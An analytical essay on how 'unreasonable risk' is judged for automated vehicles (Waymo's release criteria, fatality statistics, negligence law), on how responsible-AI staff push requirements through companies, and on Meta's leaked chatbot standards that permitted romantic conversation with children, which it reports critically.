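The decision about whether an ordinary car poses an unreasonable risk usually comes after the sale. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that the US government does not approve vehicles before release. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards, such as those for rear-view cameras and crash protection. If a feature later proves dangerous, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall on the ground that it poses an unreasonable risk. Relevant factors include how likely and severe the harm is, how many people face it, how useful the product is, and whether a better design was feasible.

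NHTSA usually applies the phrase to one feature at a time. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled cars whose software let them roll through stop signs. The recall concerned that behaviour, regardless of the cars' overall crash rate. A court may also be stricter than the regulator. Under the same statute, a manufacturer that meets every federal standard can still be liable under common law, the law built up through judges' decisions.

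Engineers used the phrase to define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The best-known standard to use this definition is ISO 26262, on the functional safety of road vehicles. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, point out that this standard covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. It applies to a broken camera, but not to a working camera whose software mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that cause harm while working as built.

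To use the definition, engineers need acceptance criteria, which are stated conditions that a system must meet before release. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which proposes a vocabulary for risk in automated driving, uses these criteria to define which level of risk is unreasonable. The risk that remains after all precautions must stay below that level. The paper also treats "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms, which a lawyer would hesitate to do. People may tolerate a risk that a manufacturer could have removed with a cheap design change, but the availability of that change is a good reason to call the risk unreasonable. In law, whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what else somebody could have done. When engineers turn the phrase into a level of risk, they can lose that comparison and leave the decision to whoever sets the level.

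According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), two main European and UN regulations on automated driving define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. The review finds it unclear how a developer should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. American companies have even less guidance. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to show that a driverless car is ready.

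### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether a release is free of unreasonable risk. Waymo's reviewers assess each candidate release against twelve criteria. A candidate release is a particular combination of software, hardware and vehicle for a particular service. The last column of the table is a simplification, because most criteria mix measurement with judgement.

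| Criterion | What reviewers look at | Rests mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the precautions | Completed work |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do | Judgement |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement passes its tests, and how risky any failures are | Completed work |
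| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a model human driver | Numbers |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | Numbers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Numbers |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of compliance, plus a review of selected events | Numbers and judgement |
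| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and others | Judgement |
| High severity | Whether tests cover the situations most likely to injure someone badly | Judgement |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every bug, assuming the worst plausible harm | Completed work |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed every risk above "very low" and met deadlines for resolving it | Completed work |
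| Field safety | Whether staff monitor cars in service and act on new dangers | Completed work |

Even the numerical criteria depend on choices. Somebody has to pick the human benchmark and adjust it to the streets where the cars will drive. Somebody also has to interpret traffic law and rewrite it as requirements that engineers can test, much as companies must do with the EU's AI Act. Experts inside Waymo propose the targets and senior staff approve them before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after seeing the results. The paper gives no target values. Favarò and colleagues think industry and regulators should agree on minimum values, but only after settling which measures to use.

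Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets and reports on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or refuses the release. Engineering, product, operations, safety and legal departments are involved, though Favarò and colleagues do not describe what happens when they disagree. A separate team prepares the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Its members are independent of the method owners but also work for Waymo.

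The board combines the twelve results by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up such different risks into a single figure. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event can stop a release, as has happened at Waymo. The board can also approve a release with conditions, such as a gradual introduction, a limit on the fleet's total mileage or no driving in dense fog. A mileage limit does not change the risk per mile, but it exposes fewer people to that risk.

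Waymo turns "unreasonable risk" into a dozen assessments and a vote by people with authority to decide, rather than a single number. This keeps more of the phrase's original meaning than a crash rate would. For example, a car that rolled through stop signs but seldom hit anyone might pass on predicted collision risk and still fail on the rules of the road. But outsiders cannot check how often the board would let a car roll through stop signs.

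### Why engineers do not simply count deaths

A company cannot run the obvious test of a driverless car before release, whether the car kills fewer people than human drivers do, because fatal crashes are so rare per mile.

Suppose that a car's true rate is r deaths per mile and that deaths happen independently of one another. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). An engineer who has seen no deaths wants to know the highest rate that is still plausible. By the usual 95% convention, this is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

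e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

About 1.26 people die per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads. The car must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000126 miles, or about 238 million, without a death to bring the upper bound down to that rate. Koopman and Widen use a slightly higher rate for human drivers, one death per 74 million miles, which gives 222 million miles.

Even a car twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 238 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of causing none. After a single death, the required distance rises to about 376 million miles. Waymo has reported driving four million miles a week. At that rate, 238 million miles would take more than a year, and the result would apply to one version of the software only if engineers left it unchanged throughout. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies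 were claiming one to three million miles each.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Two human drivers rarely make the same mistake at the same moment, but one program drives every car in a fleet. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update, or a power cut that puts out the traffic lights, could cause many severe crashes at once.

Engineers therefore use proxy measures, which stand in for a property they cannot measure directly. Less serious crashes are more common, so a fleet can produce evidence about them sooner. The next table applies the 3/n rule to several outcomes. The death rate is national, and the other rates are those Waymo uses for human drivers in the cities where it operates.

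| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0126 | 238 million |
| Crash with serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which any airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Before release, engineers also use simulated collisions and near misses. Each step from deaths to more common events gives them more data but requires another assumption. For instance, to infer the risk of deaths from minor injuries, they must assume that a computer driver's minor and fatal crashes are related in a known way. Koopman and Widen think it is not yet clear how well such predictions work.

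### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. The published figures imply about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

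Waymo's cars have now driven more than 238 million miles, but that does not settle the question about deaths. The calculation requires a record with no deaths, and many versions of the software drove those miles. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo compares its cars with people driving on city streets. The company itself considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison of deaths and publishes no separate fatality rate.

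Comparing driverless cars with the average human driver is also a problem, because that average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic emergency braking. Koopman and Widen describe how a company could fit good brakes to its cars, add a computer that drives worse than a person would in the same car, and still beat the average. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, close to the 92% reduction against all human-driven cars. If better equipment explained most of the benefit, the reduction should have been much smaller against the newer cars.

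The evidence for Waymo on serious injuries is strong. But Waymo relies on its release process, not this comparison, to justify the claim that its cars are safe enough. It uses the road data afterwards to check whether the process worked.

### What a court asks about a single crash

Koopman and Widen imagine a driverless car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing. An engineer will ask whether the crash changes the estimated rate. A court hearing a negligence claim has to decide whether this driver, at this crossing, took the care that an ordinarily prudent person would have taken. If a human driver breaks a traffic law without an excuse, American courts often treat the breach itself as negligence. As Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and millions of safe miles elsewhere have no bearing on the finding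 of negligence.

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then sue the manufacturer for negligent driving, under the rules that already apply to human drivers. Under current law, the claimant can bring a product liability claim, arguing that the product was defective. When the software has learned from data, such a claim can become an expensive dispute between experts about design. A negligence claim can start from how the car behaved on the road, which witnesses and video can often show. Courts could also keep their existing rules for sharing blame when the victim was careless too.

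However, Koopman and Widen do not want companies to use those rules to avoid responsibility. A fleet that brakes abruptly for no visible reason might have twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, with the driver behind legally at fault each time. They would therefore require companies to compare their cars with human drivers both on crashes that were the car's fault and on all crashes. Waymo publishes only the comparison of all crashes, because it regards fault as a legal question. The distinction matters for Waymo's figures, in which injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96% but front-to-rear injury crashes were down only 48%. The figures do not show how many of the remaining front-to-rear crashes a more predictable car would have avoided.

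The choice of human driver as the standard can also change how a crash is judged. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, a newsletter article, discusses a Waymo crash during a school drop-off in Santa Monica. Waymo's tests compare the car with a model driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. This standard is more demanding than the average driver, but it mainly tests how well the car reacts once a conflict has begun. Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver, who would also have adjusted to the double-parked cars and the confusion around a school. A car could react faster than any person and still fail Koopman's standard if it didn't slow down before the conflict began.

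### Average risk and individual fault

The reply to Koopman and Widen is that public policy should reduce the number of people who get hurt. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city and that driverless cars would kill 50, five of them by running red lights. If the city waits a year for engineers to fix the red-light fault, 50 more people die than if it lets the cars in at once. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND that modelled this kind of choice and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

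The argument is compelling if the figures are known, but before release the company knows about the fault and can only predict the benefit. The 3/n rule shows how long its prediction about deaths may go unconfirmed. Koopman and Widen mention that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, much earlier than one would expect from human death rates. Their caution is still justified for a new company with a few million miles. It now applies less strongly to Waymo, which has measured a large reduction in serious injuries.

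An average can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 additional pedestrians. Waymo's results show no such shift so far, since injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%. Public attitudes also weaken the argument from averages. In one survey that Koopman and Widen cite, people could tolerate a driverless car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but it had to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. A single collision in San Francisco in October 2023 halted the operations of Cruise, a Waymo competitor.

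Favarò and colleagues call average risk versus conduct in single events a false choice, and their criteria include both. They are right about liability. A city could admit the cars because they save lives, and its courts could still make the manufacturer pay for the five red-light deaths, which would give the company a reason to fix the fault. But the two criteria conflict when the Safety Board decides whether to release a car that it expects to save lives but knows will sometimes drive negligently. Koopman and Widen want such behaviour to be vanishingly rare before release. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths would accept more of it.

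### Three gaps between intention, blame and compensation

*Mind the Gaps* helps explain why a better threshold or a better lawsuit would not settle all of this. Written by people from engineering, computer science, philosophy, law and a hospital, it describes three gaps that open when people hand decisions to a machine.

The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Designers want a driverless car to drive sensibly, but they cannot list every situation on a city street. For example, an obstacle may block a lane marked with a solid line that cars may not cross. Most human drivers would carefully cross the line, but a car that obeys it may stop and be hit from behind. Koopman and Widen want manufacturers to obey traffic law and lobby to change it where it is too strict. This gives engineers a clear rule, but until the law changes,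 the car would still stop in the road.

Machine learning does not close this gap. Engineers can train a system on examples instead of writing rules, but then they have to show that it learned what they meant. Burton and colleagues describe software that might give an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, almost identical frame. Companies reduce the problem by limiting the conditions in which the car drives, for instance to mapped districts and good weather. Waymo's board uses similar limits when it approves a release.

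The responsibility gap concerns moral blame. People normally deserve blame for harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could understand the likely consequences. The engineers who trained a car may not meet either condition, because they did not choose the manoeuvre that caused the harm and could not have predicted it. But ignorance is no excuse if it comes from carelessness. A team that never tested the car near a school could not escape blame by saying it did not know how the car would behave there.

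The liability gap arises when an injured person cannot get compensation from the manufacturer, operator or user, and so bears the loss. The "computer driver" proposal is aimed at this gap. It would make the manufacturer pay for driving that falls below the human standard, which could narrow the gap even where nobody deserves moral blame.

The proposal would help less with the semantic gap. A jury decides after a crash what a careful driver would have done, while engineers need the answer before release and for situations that nobody has described yet. Engineers would learn from a verdict how one car should have behaved at one crossing, but they would still have to decide which other crossings the verdict applies to and write the test.

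## The people and tools that carry requirements between departments

After a court ruling, a new law or a change in company policy, someone has to work out what the engineers should do differently, and large technology companies now employ people for this. Responsible-AI leads decide which products to review and what the reviews should cover. Governance officers turn laws and policies into procedures and record whether teams follow them. Product counsel are lawyers who advise particular product teams, and programme managers make sure each department finishes its part before launch. *AI and Agile Software Development* (2025), the report of a research workshop, describes similar jobs inside small product teams, including AI compliance officers, data governance leads and "ethics champions".

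Most research on these jobs concerns fairness or "AI ethics" rather than safety in the narrower sense, but the work is much the same. In both cases, staff have to turn a disputed term into tasks for colleagues who don't report to them.

Researchers have two main explanations for why carrying requirements between departments so often fails. The first is that departments use different terms, or the same terms differently, so a better form or a colleague with interactional expertise should solve the problem. The second is that departments understand one another well enough, but their managers reward them for different things and the people in between can't overrule anyone, so better tools should change little. This resembles Carlile's distinction between groups that misunderstand each other and groups whose interests conflict.

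### Bridging and piggybacking

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 people at 17 companies, including data scientists, designers and product managers, for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*. They interviewed 17 of the participants and held five workshops.

The participants did a lot of work to connect departments, usually on top of their official jobs. Engineers and data scientists tended to judge a model by its outputs. Designers and product managers thought more about customers but often could not turn a customer's concern into a test. One product manager turned regular team meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where everyone reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives for each use of the product. At every step, the product side had to state a fairness requirement and the engineers had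 to say how they would implement it. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through realistic situations. An engineer at a small consultancy got the same questions so often that she wrote a crash course in her spare time, and her company later gave it to every new employee.

Some of this worked as the vocabulary explanation predicts. A designer who sketched the connections between colleagues' measures at such meetings said people began to collaborate "because they finally understood each other's goals".

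Explaining was not always enough. A data scientist at a large company wrote checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company rejected them several times. Every team already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching an AI feature, so a colleague suggested adding the fairness questions to it, which meant nobody had to persuade teams to fill in another form. Deng and colleagues call this tactic piggybacking. Questions on the same subject succeeded in a compulsory form after failing as a voluntary checklist, which suggests that the checklist had lacked authority rather than clarity. But this is one participant's account, and it shows only that teams had to answer the questions, not that they changed any product. The tactic also requires an existing procedure, and all the participants who used the privacy process worked for companies with at least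 25,000 employees.

Others took advantage of engineers' respect for numbers. The product manager who ran the co-evaluation meetings also scored models from 1 to 10, giving low scores to those whose teams showed no analysis of fairness or explainability. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager explained. The score attracted attention but also changed the requirement, because, as the manager described it, a team could improve its score by producing an analysis, whatever the analysis found. Another product manager acknowledged that such numbers were often inaccurate proxies for harm.

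The work was hard on the people who did it, and most of the companies ignored it in annual evaluations. When a designer scheduled a second workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already found the answer at the last one. The engineer who wrote the crash course was frustrated by colleagues who dodged responsibility but, as a woman of colour, felt uncomfortable lecturing them about it. All 23 participants already worked on fairness and had volunteered to discuss it, so the study provides little evidence of how the colleagues they were trying to persuade viewed the work.

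### Persuasion without authority

*Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports a study by Sanna Ali and three co-authors. Ali interviewed 25 technology employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, at companies with 6,000 to several hundred thousand staff. She expected ethics workers to behave like entrepreneurs, selling their services to one product team after another, and the interviews largely confirmed this. Some product teams declined to work with them. Others brought them in so close to launch that there was time for only a few fixes. If the ethics workers asked for a delay, the manager in charge could refuse.

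Ali's findings support the power explanation, and her remedy, more bureaucracy, is consistent with it. At some companies, product teams complete an impact assessment early on and the ethics team reviews it. If the product has a sensitive use, such as bail or sentencing, and could treat some groups unfairly, the ethics team stays involved until the end. Ali prefers this system because ethics staff no longer have to convince each team that their work is worthwhile. She also warns that product teams may tick the boxes for steps they are willing to take and ignore the rest.

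In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer examined what happens after ethics staff find a problem. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies.

Judging by the interviews, staff spend much of their week finding out what other teams are planning. One researcher on a new ethics team relied on "folk knowledge" to learn which products it should audit. Others survey engineers to find out which models the company runs, what data they use and who owns them. They often discover that the original developers have left and nobody understands the whole system. Staff also give talks, build measurements that several products can share, and read product teams' documents before a launch. Then they negotiate over which problems the product team must fix immediately and which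 can wait for a later version.

The people who carry requirements between departments have much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem seldom gets in a product team's way, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. One ethics team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but a team member said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team kept the ability to respond to them because it would help sell the product, and accepted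 stricter limits elsewhere as a compromise.

A lack of shared vocabulary can't explain all of this. Several participants said their companies already knew about some of the problems that made the news after generative AI launches, and had chosen not to prioritise them. Vocabulary still mattered, because ethics staff struggled to describe a possible future harm as concretely as a product manager could describe next quarter's revenue. Even if they had described it better, they would still have been asking someone else to give up part of that revenue.

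Participants in a study by Ahlawat and colleagues made headway with three arguments: that a fix would satisfy a regulator, improve the product, or end a public crisis. The legal argument worked best. One participant recommended using lawyers as arbitrators, because a single lawyer who declares something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. This is good evidence for the role of power, because the lawyer doesn't need to improve anyone's understanding of fairness. But Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately did not recruit legal or policy teams, and product counsel might give a less flattering account of their own influence.

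Each argument also narrows the requirement. If staff rely on the law, they concentrate on what it covers. One team worked on helping users understand AI decisions until its company moved it to compliance, and a member felt that the team now served the business rather than the people using the product. If staff rely on product quality, they struggle to justify fixing harm to a small group, because it barely affects the average user. A product manager said that when there was no near-term legal risk and fairness would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Ahlawat and colleagues call the result minimum viable ethics, after the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

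Some ethics staff thought this division of authority was right. The scientist who joined three months before launch disliked the compromises but still thought product managers should make the final decision, since they also had to consider cost and usefulness. This is a reasonable argument for letting product managers weigh everything together, but it is less convincing as a reason to let them do so alone, when their own goals depend on the launch.

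The jobs were insecure. Several participants lost theirs before or after the interviews. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked someone else to continue part of the work as a volunteer. Even people with secure jobs depended on allies, such as executives who would support a fix that product leaders opposed.

### Formal roles, familiar complaints

The interviews with the bridging staff and the ethics teams date from 2023 or earlier. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, and found that companies have made the work more formal. Early studies mostly described self-appointed advocates who improvised, while studies since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests, internal audits and committees drawn from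 several departments. Some staff now have performance targets that include documentation, roughly what participants in the 2023 study of bridging work lacked.

This revises the earlier picture of people working in their spare time but does not settle why they fail. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies give the work lower priority than other AI development, so at least 80 must report both.

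Data scientists often can't explain the results of a fairness audit to compliance staff, and compliance staff often can't turn a policy into instructions for data scientists. One study in the review found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model. Better training might have prevented this mistake, but the practitioners were also looking for a way to pass, so it is hard to separate lack of knowledge from incentives.

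The counts measure how often each complaint appears, not how much damage each problem does. About two-thirds of the studies used interviews, and an ethics specialist may notice a colleague's ignorance or a manager's indifference more readily than their own unclear instructions. Nearly all the participants came from Western countries, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of the industry under study.

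For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where "RAI" means responsible AI, Nahar, Yang and colleagues conducted interviews and also observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one organisation in 2023. Its governance team had prepared templates, training and step-by-step instructions. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and completed only the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task. Another team completed the assessment templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that governance staff attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing.

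The data scientists had instructions they could follow, which counts against a simple vocabulary explanation. Client deadlines gave them a reason to hurry, as the power explanation predicts. But Nahar and colleagues thought the main obstacle was motivation, because the data scientists did not believe the risks applied to their own work.

To change this, the researchers used a language model to write short, surprising stories about harm from the kind of system each person built. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing work on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the one disabled employee who depends on it. The researchers tried the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Those who read them spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary stories, and found five times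 as many new categories of harm. So people may ignore a requirement they understand and have the authority to act on, simply because they can't imagine it mattering. However, Nahar and colleagues measured attention during a study session and did not test whether it would last when practitioners faced a client's deadline.

### Tools for seeing the same system

Software companies traditionally limit how much departments need to know about each other. A designer specifies what the user will see, and an engineer builds it without studying the users. For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 people at 14 organisations and found that this arrangement works badly for AI. In an app that creates to-do lists from emails, for example, the designer has to help decide which emails belong in the training data and what counts as a task. Successful teams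 improvised documents, which the researchers call "leaky abstractions", to share details that one side would normally hide from the other. The study supports the vocabulary explanation, or at least the view that departments need more information about each other's work.

*AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a web tool based on a similar idea, is meant to help product managers and designers find harmful design choices before engineers build anything. A developer describes the planned system in a series of linked blocks, one for each stage of development from defining the problem to collecting feedback. Each block has a prompt, for instance to explain where the training data will come from. A colleague then answers a matching question, such as whether the data raise privacy concerns. In the full version, the colleague can also invent people whom the system might affect and have a language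 model simulate their reactions.

Wu and colleagues tested AI LEGO with 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers wrote plans for three systems adapted from real AI incidents, using Google Docs for one and AI LEGO for the other two. The 12 product managers and designers then spent about 15 minutes looking for problems in each plan. For the Google Docs plans, they also had an established worksheet for identifying harms.

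| Tool | Average number of problems found | Median likelihood of harm (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs and worksheet | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO without simulated people | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with simulated people | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two researchers rated the likelihood and severity of each harm without knowing which tool had produced it. The reviewers found nearly three times as many problems with the full version as with Google Docs, and those problems were more likely to cause harm but not significantly more severe. This limitation is important for a safety team, because finding one potentially fatal problem is more useful than finding several plausible annoyances.

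The result is still fairly good evidence that vocabulary matters. The reviewers had complained about jargon and inconsistent structure in the Google Docs plans, and they found more when the plans were easier to follow. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from clearer plans and how much from better questions, since AI LEGO changed both. The simulated people account for the difference between its two versions, although two designers worried that their reactions lacked real-world context or accuracy.

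The experiment could not test the power explanation. The members of each team were strangers, worked in separate sessions and had no product to launch. No developer had to accept a criticism or miss a deadline because of one. Some participants felt that the tool would give them better arguments against a developer. One designer said she had not considered who in her organisation would want a tool for finding fault. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's design assumes developers will cooperate, and they leave the effects on power and accountability to future studies in real companies.

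A tool for regulatory sandboxes has to connect a company with a public authority as well as engineers with lawyers. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) built one for sandboxes under the EU's AI Act, described in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*. The user describes an AI system, matches legal requirements to measurements, and picks tests or checklists from a catalogue. Company staff, technical experts and regulators can then comment on the results in a shared dashboard, and the software produces a report.

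The designers revised the tool over three rounds. They first described the concept to ten people at a technology conference, and only the technical ones really understood it. For the second round, they built a working prototype and showed it to 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop that included national authorities. These audiences found it too focused on technical testing, because some lower-risk systems need only a checklist and some companies did not know how to classify their system. The designers added checklists and a classification form, and about 70 people at the next edition of the technology conference responded well to the new version.

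So far, this work shows that a group of experts can build a translation tool that half its intended users can't read, and that showing the tool to those users helps. Landa-Oregi and colleagues gathered feedback from demonstrations and discussions and left the qualitative evaluation for future work. They have not yet shown that the tool helps a company and a regulator agree on what a requirement means.

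The paper treats the main difficulty as one of understanding, and its example supports this. An object detector that is right 99% of the time may be good enough for a security camera but far too unreliable for spotting pedestrians from a car, so engineers and regulators have to interpret the figure together. But the catalogue may also influence the negotiation. If it contains three tests of robustness, a busy company will probably treat robustness as whatever those tests measure, and the people who chose them will have largely decided what counts as robust. The dashboard also can't remove conflicts of interest. The paper reports the European Parliament's concern that companies might deliberately choose countries with less strict sandboxes, which a company could do even if it fully understood the requirements.

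### Finding a problem and getting it fixed

Vocabulary seems to matter most early on, because a team can't fix a problem that nobody has managed to describe. AI LEGO suggests that better tools help people describe more problems. Power seems to matter most afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to pay for a fix, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff rarely control that decision.

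Power also matters earlier, because the racial-bias questions reached product teams only once they were part of a compulsory form. But compulsion has limits, since the team that filled in its templates after finishing the work satisfied its clients without examining any risk in time to act on it.

Interactional expertise therefore becomes more valuable as reviewers gain authority. A reviewer who misunderstands the product does little damage if engineers can ignore the advice, but one who can stop a launch may block a useful product or demand a fix that makes things worse. One company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues hurriedly added a list of blocked words before a public demonstration, and the list broke other systems.

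*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) uses two case studies of public policy to argue that researchers influence AI governance through meaningful relationships as well as by translating their findings. Inside companies, ethics staff likewise used friendly contacts to learn how a product worked and to be heard by the people responsible for it. But this influence can disappear when someone in the relationship changes jobs.

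Researchers could test the two explanations directly by giving some product teams a better tool, others a reviewer who can delay the launch, and others both, then counting the serious problems each group fixed. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed in 2026 used controlled experiments.

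## A rulebook approved by every department: Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters revealed that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had a rulebook that allowed its AI chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the detailed rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". With these approvals, Meta seemed to have solved a problem that ethics staff in the interview studies often complained about: product teams consulted them late and then overruled them.

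The document was more than 200 pages long. It defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the chatbots, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

### Rules made of examples

The standards paired sample requests with acceptable and unacceptable responses. For example, the chatbot was to refuse outright two requests for sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, but it could deflect a third with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. If a user asked for a picture of children fighting, the chatbot could show a boy punching a girl but not a realistic image of one small girl impaling another.

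General aims leave so much open that two contractors told to avoid gratuitous violence may disagree about the same picture. To prevent this, somebody picks a request close to the limit and writes one reply that passes and one that fails. A contractor can then judge a new reply by which of the two it resembles more. When developers train a model on many such judgements, it learns to produce the kind of reply that people accepted. Once the examples are written, nobody has to think about the original aim. The two examples set the limit, and contractors have to guess about replies that fall between them.

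The standards were presumably meant to ensure that a chatbot never sexualised children, but in practice they distinguished between kinds of wording. They allowed romantic or sensual conversation with a child, and they allowed praise of a child's attractiveness, even in an example involving an eight-year-old. They prohibited language that presented a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

The entries on violence use a scale of severity, since most people would find a picture of a punch less disturbing than one of an impalement. Treating romance with children the same way assumes that a mild form of it is acceptable. The writers could have ruled it out completely, as they did with a request in the Swift entries. But some dangers are hard to describe with single replies. A child safety specialist might worry about weeks of affectionate messages to a lonely twelve-year-old, none of which would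 break the rules by its wording alone.

The document also said that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Such a caveat makes sense in rules for moderating users' posts, because a social media company tolerates many posts it dislikes. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a company producing the material itself is different from it allowing users to post it.

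The caveat would not have helped a contractor much either. Suppose a chatbot drafts two replies to a flirtatious teenager, one that kindly changes the subject and one that flirts back. If the contractor can only mark each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, both may pass, and the ratings would not teach the model to prefer the better one. Developers would need further instructions about which acceptable replies to prefer.

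### Meta's explanations

Meta removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited sexualised content about children and sexualised role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. The company had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised and declined to release the updated document. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports a second explanation from a Meta representative, that the passages were hypotheticals rather than actual policy.

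The second explanation is hard to accept, because a contractor using a rulebook of hypothetical examples will reasonably accept a reply it lists as acceptable. The first may be true, but it does not explain how the error got through. Someone may have added the examples after the departments approved the document, or the reviewers may not have read that part closely. They may also have read it and thought that a ban on sexualised language still allowed romantic language.

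US senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to ask Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, how staff had produced and approved the document, how they added examples, and whether the people testing the chatbots used it. He also pointed out that the examples involved children whom Meta claims to keep off its platforms. Neither the reporting nor the later court judgment answers his questions about the approval process.

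### How several approvals can miss the same problem

Every department may have approved the rulebook without anyone deciding whether a chatbot should be romantic with a child. This is an interpretation, since the public record does not show what each reviewer considered. A lawyer might have checked whether the permitted replies broke any law. Policy staff might have asked whether Meta could defend the rules against accusations of censorship, and engineers might have asked whether contractors could apply them consistently. The chief ethicist, with 200 pages to read, might have concentrated on other disputed subjects, such as race, and left the rules on children to the child safety specialists. Each of them could have done their part competently and assumed from the other approvals that somebody had judged whether the rules themselves were acceptable.

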